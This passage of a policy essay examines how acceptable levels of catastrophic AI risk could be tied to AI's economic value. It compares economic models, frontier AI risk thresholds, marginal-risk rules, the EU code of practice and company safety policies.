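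In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids that dispute by counting only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. AI then raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

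The 97% figure describes only the effect on average lifespan, so it would be a mistake to read it as an acceptable risk. Killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 56, but few people would call that an improvement. Jones's model likewise treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people instinctively treat these differently, and that doing so could lower the acceptable risk.

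### How much the value of life matters

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction from an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with future wellbeing discounted at 3%. The limit is 45% under log utility, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 with a curvature of 2. With the same growth and discounting and a curvature of 2, Jones's utility function gives a limit of about 8%, which is thousands of times higher.

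The difference comes from how much a year of life is worth. In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, life has no value at a minimum level of consumption and gains value as consumption rises above it. Their results fit only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars per year and the minimum is set at $1. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Nobody values safety that highly in practice, so these very low limits are weak evidence against Jones. With log utility, the same assumption makes a year of life worth only about 11 years of consumption, so the result is closer to Jones's.

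Their paper also shows how little weight discounting can give to distant harm. With a curvature of 1.5 and the same growth and discounting, society would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a 3% discount rate, a year that far away counts for less than three-thousandths of a present one. A regulator who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive now can't use these results.

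Growiec and Prettner argue more persuasively that a few political leaders or company chiefs will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their public behaviour suggests they are unusually willing to take existential risks. If these leaders have roughly log utility and most other people have a curvature of 2, the leaders could accept about seven times the risk that the public would.

### Why the two methods differ by a factor of millions

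Jones's 4.9% is about 27 million times the 2 in a billion from the shipping formula. Both figures are limits on acceptable risk, and neither depends on an estimate of the actual risk, so the gap has little to do with how dangerous AI is. Four changes turn one figure into the other.

| Step | Factor | Extinction risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping formula with $47 billion | | 1.8 in a billion a year |
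| Give extinction the whole allowance | 23 | 43 in a billion a year |
| Replace the airline-based limit with a VPF of $7 million | 20 | 840 in a billion a year |
| Replace one company's revenue with world output | 2,500 | 0.2% a year |
| Set decades of faster growth against a single risk | 23 | 4.9%, once |

The largest factor comes from whether the calculation counts only a company's own sales, as the shipping formula does, or AI's transformation of the whole economy, as Jones does.

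In the last step, faster growth is worth about 17 years of today's consumption to each person, rather than the one year in the formula. The rest of that factor comes from a lower value of life relative to consumption.

Replacing the airline rate with the VPF changes the purpose of the limit. The shipping formula bases AI's limit on another industry's safety record and allows about 7 deaths per billion dollars at its upper limit. The VPF allows about 143, because it only requires an activity's benefits to outweigh its risks. Jones's model has the same requirement and is a form of the justification test. It can show that AI would be too dangerous even if it delivered everything its developers promise, but a risk below 4.9% could still be far higher than necessary.

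### The option to wait

At the highest acceptable risk, people on average gain nothing from AI, because the danger cancels out the benefit of growth. The calculation also compares taking the risk now with never taking it. Suppose AI would carry a 4% risk today and a 2% risk after another year of safety work. With Jones's numbers and a curvature of 2, the 4% risk is acceptable today. But waiting is much better, because people would lose the equivalent of about eight months of today's consumption from a year's delay, while halving the risk is worth nearly seven years of it.

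Smaller safety gains don't always justify a delay. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. In this scenario, AI would bring growth of 30% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which the pause cuts to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total wellbeing only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the best case, it adds 3.27% to the value of the future. In other cases, people lose up to about 0.4% because they wait longer for the growth. Houlden also lets the economy grow by 2% a year after the AI is switched off, whereas Jones's first version has no growth after that point. In one case, this change shortens the optimal period for running the AI from 37 years to 15.

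Delay also leads to deaths. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if AI had brought new medicines sooner. He compares the choice to risky surgery, which a patient might postpone until a better method is available but can't postpone forever. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. Discounting the future at 3% makes the best delay longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

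The test is also unsafe to use repeatedly. If a society accepted a 4.9% risk for each new generation of AI, its chance of survival would fall below 50% after 14 generations. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* warns that repeated decisions of this kind lead to ruin. A regulator could partly address this by counting only the benefit each new model adds. Once growth has reached 10% a year, a second AI that keeps it there adds no benefit that would justify more risk. But a developer could argue that each model adds a little more growth or a few more years of life, so the regulator would also need to limit the total risk over time.

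### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. This corresponds to the ALARP stage of regulation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

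In his main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. He ignores future generations and concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of simulations. In 33% it is zero, mostly because the risk is tiny or the spending achieves little. Gilson reports that 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

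These percentages seem too high on the paper's own figures. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and, in his model, remove only two-thirds of that risk. The units probably don't match, since the value of life is in years of consumption but income is in decades. If both used the same unit, the first dollar spent in the main case would bring about 42 cents of benefit, so people who cared only about their own lives should spend nothing. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in another version, would raise the benefit to about $1.27 and justify some spending. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages probably have the same problem.

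His simpler argument, that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth a great deal of money, doesn't depend on the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under the assumptions in Jones's main case, the money would lower it by only about 0.034 points. To be worthwhile, safety spending on that scale would therefore have to lower the risk about two and a half times as much as he assumes, unless people also value future generations.

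## Writing value into AI safety rules

Most AI developers' safety policies don't state how much risk is acceptable, so they contain no number for a regulator to multiply by economic value. They rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger added safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends setting a limit on risk first and using it to help choose the capability thresholds. AI's economic value could then affect the risk limit, the capability thresholds, or the decision to release a particular model.

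### Three trade-offs behind a limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, anyone who sets a risk threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

They accept that a more beneficial activity can have a looser risk threshold, and cite shipping's ratio of deaths to revenue as a precedent. But they worry that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. A limit based on revenue would then be too strict for a model that mainly helps researchers who pay little for it. Revenue can also overstate a model's value.

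If safeguards are expensive, a regulator can loosen the risk limit, or keep it fixed and consider cost only when deciding how far below the limit a developer must reduce risk, as under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A fixed limit is safer for AI because a developer who could get a looser one by pointing to expensive safeguards would have little reason to look for cheaper ones.

A regulator who worries more about missing a danger than about blocking a safe model will want a margin of safety. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and risk estimates could be too low by a factor of ten. The developer would then have to show an estimate of at most 1 in 100,000. If the limit were also proportional to a value estimate that could be twice the true figure, the regulator would have to halve this to 1 in 200,000.

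Other industries' limits offer little guidance on how much risk to accept from AI. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from one another, yet Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They suggest that regulators may need to do a systematic cost-benefit analysis for AI because its benefits may be unlike any other industry's.

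Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues are more doubtful in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They point out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified. They list robust decision making as one alternative, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. A regulator using it might loosen a limit only if the extra risk looked worthwhile even with a low estimate of AI's benefits and a high estimate of its dangers. That would stop developers from benefiting from uncertainty, but it would also keep out some models that would have turned out well.

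### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

To turn a risk limit into a limit on ability, Koessler and colleagues would model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, then find the level at which the risk exceeds the limit. The table uses invented numbers to show how value would affect the result. It assumes that people attempt 20 mass-casualty biological attacks a year, and that the regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that one succeeds.

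| What the model can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added chance per year | Safeguards needed at a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Safeguards needed at a limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook questions | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | None | None |
| Solve problems in laboratory work | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Enough to remove 75% of the added risk | Enough to remove 50% |

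The capability threshold is the ability to solve laboratory problems. If the model's value doubles and the limit doubles with it, the threshold stays the same but the safeguards can be weaker. If the value quadruples, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 and the model needs no safeguards. A regulator who indexes the limit to value should therefore publish how strong the safeguards must be at each level of value, because the capability threshold alone won't show that they are getting weaker.

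Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform capability thresholds without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A company might find that a capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capabilities bring substantial benefits.

That second reason is hard to reconcile with their reading of rules like HSE's, under which no benefit justifies a risk above the limit. They think such rules apply to using a threshold, and that benefits should always count in defining one. But a company that keeps a threshold because of its benefits is counting those benefits twice, since the limit already allows for them. In the laboratory example, benefits could first raise the limit to 2 in 10,000 and then be used to justify skipping the safeguards that even the higher limit requires. A regulator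 can prevent this by letting benefits count only in setting the limit.

### Risks that no benefit can justify

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley paper by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), calls intolerable risks "absolute" and says no benefit could excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. For lesser risks, it recommends that regulators give guidance on how to weigh substantial dangers against substantial benefits. This leaves room for a risk limit that rises with an activity's economic value, but only up to a fixed ceiling.

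Their definition of an intolerable risk is very broad, though. It covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, but also inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in values. An absolute limit is convincing for a pandemic that could kill millions, but much less so for economic loss, because the people who gain from AI could compensate those who lose. A regulator who applied the same limit to both would probably have to make exceptions for economic loss, and developers would then ask for exceptions for pandemic risk too.

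Raman and colleagues would set thresholds well before the intolerable outcome, at "substantial" rather than "severe" risk. They suggest setting them even lower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For example, a developer might stop when a model is halfway to a human expert's ability in chemical or biological weapons.

They also argue that some thresholds should give no credit for safeguards, since users can now get around nearly all of them. Under that rule, the model that solves laboratory problems would fail at the original limit no matter what safeguards its developer added. An indexed limit would allow its release only once its value had quadrupled, so the developer's whole case for release would depend on the value estimate.

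### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk from tools already available. Koessler and colleagues think it is usually the right quantity to limit where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

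The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's. If the baseline moves, total risk can keep rising without anyone noticing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 in 10,000, and a rule lets each new model raise it by up to 10% over the best model already available. If developers released one model a month that raised it by the full 10%, the chance would be almost ten times as high after two years, even though every release complied with the rule.

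Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this. Once developers had used up the permitted 10%, no later model could add risk unless someone reduced it elsewhere. A latecomer might fairly complain that its rivals had taken the whole allowance. That is a reason to divide the allowance in advance, but not to create a new one for every release.

A related objection appears in the discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where its author criticises institutions for using marginal risk to justify unacceptable risk-taking. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Removing any one developer would lower it only to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points. All three would pass a five-point limit on marginal risk, even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

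A small marginal risk is also a weak reason to release a model if the release's marginal benefit is small. When a competitor already offers an equally capable and dangerous model, another release may add little danger, but customers don't gain much from it either.

### The EU Code and company policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

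Under the code, a developer compares its model's risks with acceptance criteria and leaves a margin of safety. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for changes such as improvements to the model after testing, for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do, and for users who get around the safeguards. Each of these could make the risk estimate wrong. Higher profits from a model don't make its tests more accurate, so they don't justify a smaller margin.

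Cost has a limited role in the code's general principles. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception depends on evidence of safety, so a developer couldn't use it merely to save money. The AI Act also requires measures to be proportionate to the risks, which supports looser requirements for a safer model, but not for a more valuable one.

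Economic value could still influence how much risk developers accept, because they write their own acceptance criteria. A company that chose looser criteria for its most valuable model would in effect be indexing acceptable risk to value. The code calls for developers to report their reasons for proceeding with a model, so regulators can ask whether the model's expected revenue influenced the criteria.

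Some company policies refer to benefits directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta paired risk assessments with benefit assessments in its 2025 framework, and that Anthropic weighed risks and benefits in defining the deployment standards in its policy from the same year. Google's 2018 AI principles allowed a project with a material risk of harm only where the company believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold. It sets no exchange rate between harm and benefit, so an outsider can't tell whether twice the benefit would justify twice the risk or ten times the risk.

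The policies also differ in what happens at a threshold. In 2025, reaching one of Meta's thresholds could mean not releasing a model or stopping its development, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's triggered particular safety and security standards. Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. An indexed limit would have to work differently in each policy, and could determine whether Meta releases a model, how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, or how much risk may remain under a Google DeepMind safety case.

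### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's 2026 policy also takes competition into account. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Like indexing, this policy lets a company accept more risk when it would lose more by stopping, but that allowance depends on rivals' progress rather than the model's value. If Anthropic's revenue doubled while its closest rival stayed a month behind, an indexed limit would double, but the case for pausing under the policy wouldn't change. If the rival instead fell a year behind and revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would have the lead it needs to pause, even though the indexed limit wouldn't move.

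The two approaches can even have opposite effects. When a rival is about to release a similar model, customers lose little by waiting, so releasing Anthropic's model immediately brings little benefit. A limit indexed to that benefit would be strictest in a close race, when the policy makes a pause least likely.

The best argument for requiring a lead is that a developer that pauses alone may make nobody safer. But every developer can reason this way, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes. A lead condition on its own also sets no maximum risk, unlike an indexed limit, which caps risk at each level of value.

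A regulator doesn't need a lead condition for companies under its authority, because it can require all of them to stop together. Foreign rivals are a harder problem. If a government accepts more risk because of them, it should at least state how much more.

### Revenue that brings more duties

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 place more duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A value-indexed threshold, like the one used in shipping, would instead allow those developers more risk.

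The case for these laws resembles the view that the perfume plant should do more for its neighbours because it can afford to. A large developer can pay for tests and reports that might ruin a start-up. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer could train a dangerous model before selling anything, and the extra duties would apply only after it made sales. The EU's AI Act instead uses training compute, and presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk too, but a regulator can measure it before the model has any customers.

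The table compares the effects of these rules, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Rule | The developer's revenue doubles | A rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Value-indexed limit | Permitted risk doubles | No change unless the developer loses sales |
| Pausing only with a lead | No change | The developer has less reason to pause |
| Marginal-risk limit measured from the best rival | No change | Permitted total risk rises if the rival's model is riskier than the old baseline |
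| SB 53 and SB 315 | More duties if revenue passes $500 million | No change |

A regulator could combine revenue-triggered duties with indexing. A developer whose revenue grew from $400 million to $4 billion would then get ten times the risk allowance and have to provide more evidence about its risks. That would be reasonable, since an error in the risk estimate matters more when the allowance is larger.

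### A ceiling that value can't lift

A regulator that wants acceptable risk to depend on economic value could copy the structure of the British port rules, with a fixed ceiling and a lower line that rises with value. For example, the ceiling could be a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that a developer's systems cause an accident that kills a million people. The lower line could be 1 in 10 million for every $10 billion of yearly value to society, so a developer worth $50 billion a year would have a line of 1 in 2 million. If its risk fell between the line and the ceiling, the developer would have to show that its benefits justify the risk. If its risk fell below the line, it would avoid that review but still have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

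The ceiling limits the damage from a bad value estimate, but only when the estimate is above $1 trillion. If the developer persuaded the regulator that the activity was worth $100 billion, the line would rise to 1 in a million, which is still a tenth of the ceiling.

The objection is that a fixed ceiling could block a system with enormous benefits. A model at five times this ceiling would cause an average of 50 deaths a year through such accidents. If it also led to medicines that saved 500,000 people a year, keeping it off the market would be a terrible mistake. The developer might be able to offer the medical uses separately, with the dangerous abilities restricted. If it couldn't, the legislature could raise the ceiling for everyone after a public debate, which would be better than letting the regulator make an exception for one company.

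A ceiling this low is also hard to enforce, because estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by factors of thousands or more. The regulator could instead use the ceiling to choose a capability that no developer may release without specified safeguards. But a system may be too dangerous to deploy with any safeguards if attackers can remove them, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts.

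### Indexing below the ceiling

As the Schiphol case suggested, the main advantage of indexing is that it makes the regulator decide in advance how much risk a given amount of value justifies. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about thresholds in general, since companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. An indexed threshold also directs reviews towards developers that create a lot of risk for little benefit.

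The case against writing value into AI safety rules is that AI's benefits may be too hard to measure. Caputo and colleagues give the example of predicting how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. Even a good forecast of economic growth wouldn't settle how to weigh that growth against deaths from a terrorist attack. They conclude that risk managers should concentrate on harm until measurement improves. They also raise the possibility of assigning a system to a risk tier first, then considering whether its benefits justify release despite a high risk. This would let benefits override the limit after it was set, as they did at Schiphol.

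A sensible compromise is to start with a fixed threshold for review and index it to a model's value later, once independent estimates of that value roughly agree. In the meantime, companies could argue in a review that a model's benefits justify its risk.

The regulator also has to decide which safeguards a developer may skip if its risk limit is higher. Caputo and colleagues contrast a risk budget with safeguards that a regulator requires regardless of cost. Under a risk budget, developers can choose any mix of safeguards that reduces the risk enough. A developer could compare a $500,000 filter that reduces misuse by 10% with other ways to get the same reduction. This encourages cheaper and better safeguards, but if the limit rises with economic value, a valuable enough company could skip the filter altogether.

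Fixed requirements avoid that problem but can lock in methods that soon become outdated. They make the most sense for measures that nearly every frontier developer needs, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. A thief can do the same harm with the weights whether the model earned $1 billion or $50 billion, so those requirements shouldn't be looser for more valuable models.

### Independent estimates of value

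Under an indexed limit, a developer can make its risk look more acceptable by underestimating the risk or overestimating the value. A developer whose true risk is 80% above its true limit would appear to be 3% below the limit if it reported a risk 30% too low and a value 30% too high. Either error would be hard to spot because both estimates are so uncertain.

Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to make risk estimates harder to manipulate, such as using outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack. A regulator could use the same methods for estimates of value. One team might estimate a model's sales while another estimates what customers would have used without it. Neither team would know how much value the developer had to show to pass.

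Using independent estimators would cost money and could delay a release by months. The estimators would need confidential data, and those who depended on AI companies for future work might be reluctant to disappoint those companies. The regulator would also have to specify first whether to measure revenue or consumer surplus, because making the estimators independent doesn't settle which is right. For a developer far below the line, a rough estimate would be enough, because no plausible error would change the result.

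### Review dates

AI's risks and revenues can both change greatly within a year, so a risk limit needs an expiry date. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A new way around its safeguards could make a system more dangerous even if its developer had changed nothing.

When risk thresholds are indexed to value, frequent reviews can put a model over its threshold even though it has become no more dangerous. If a developer's value fell from $50 billion to $25 billion, its threshold would halve, and a model that had been comfortably below the old threshold might be above the new one. The regulator could give the developer time to strengthen its safeguards before a review began. Raising the threshold needs more caution, because a rise in sales isn't evidence that people will accept more risk. The regulator could lower the threshold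 automatically when value falls but require a public decision before raising it.

Review dates do little to limit the risk from open-weight models. Raman and colleagues point out that a company that controls access to its model can withdraw it quickly, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a forecast of a model's economic value turns out to be wrong, the extra risk accepted because of it will already be permanent. Until regulators can correct such mistakes, they should not consider economic value when setting risk limits for these models.

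### Who decides

Developers shouldn't decide how much risk a given amount of economic value justifies, because they would receive much of the revenue while other people bore much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, and Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to determine how much risk society accepts. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set intolerable-risk thresholds. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and aircraft makers have to meet it.

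The strongest reason to give developers some role is that they know most about their models. Governments know more about terrorist groups and weaknesses in national infrastructure. Developers could therefore supply data on capabilities and use, and a regulator could combine it with intelligence about threats, without letting developers choose the limit.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. A country that collects taxes from a large AI company may be tempted to set a generous exchange rate, especially if many of the people at risk live elsewhere. Raman and colleagues note that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A legislature could reduce this bias by hearing from people who would bear the risk, then voting on the ceiling and the exchange rate itself, so that the regulator only applies them. It should also count deaths abroad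 if it counts revenue from customers there.
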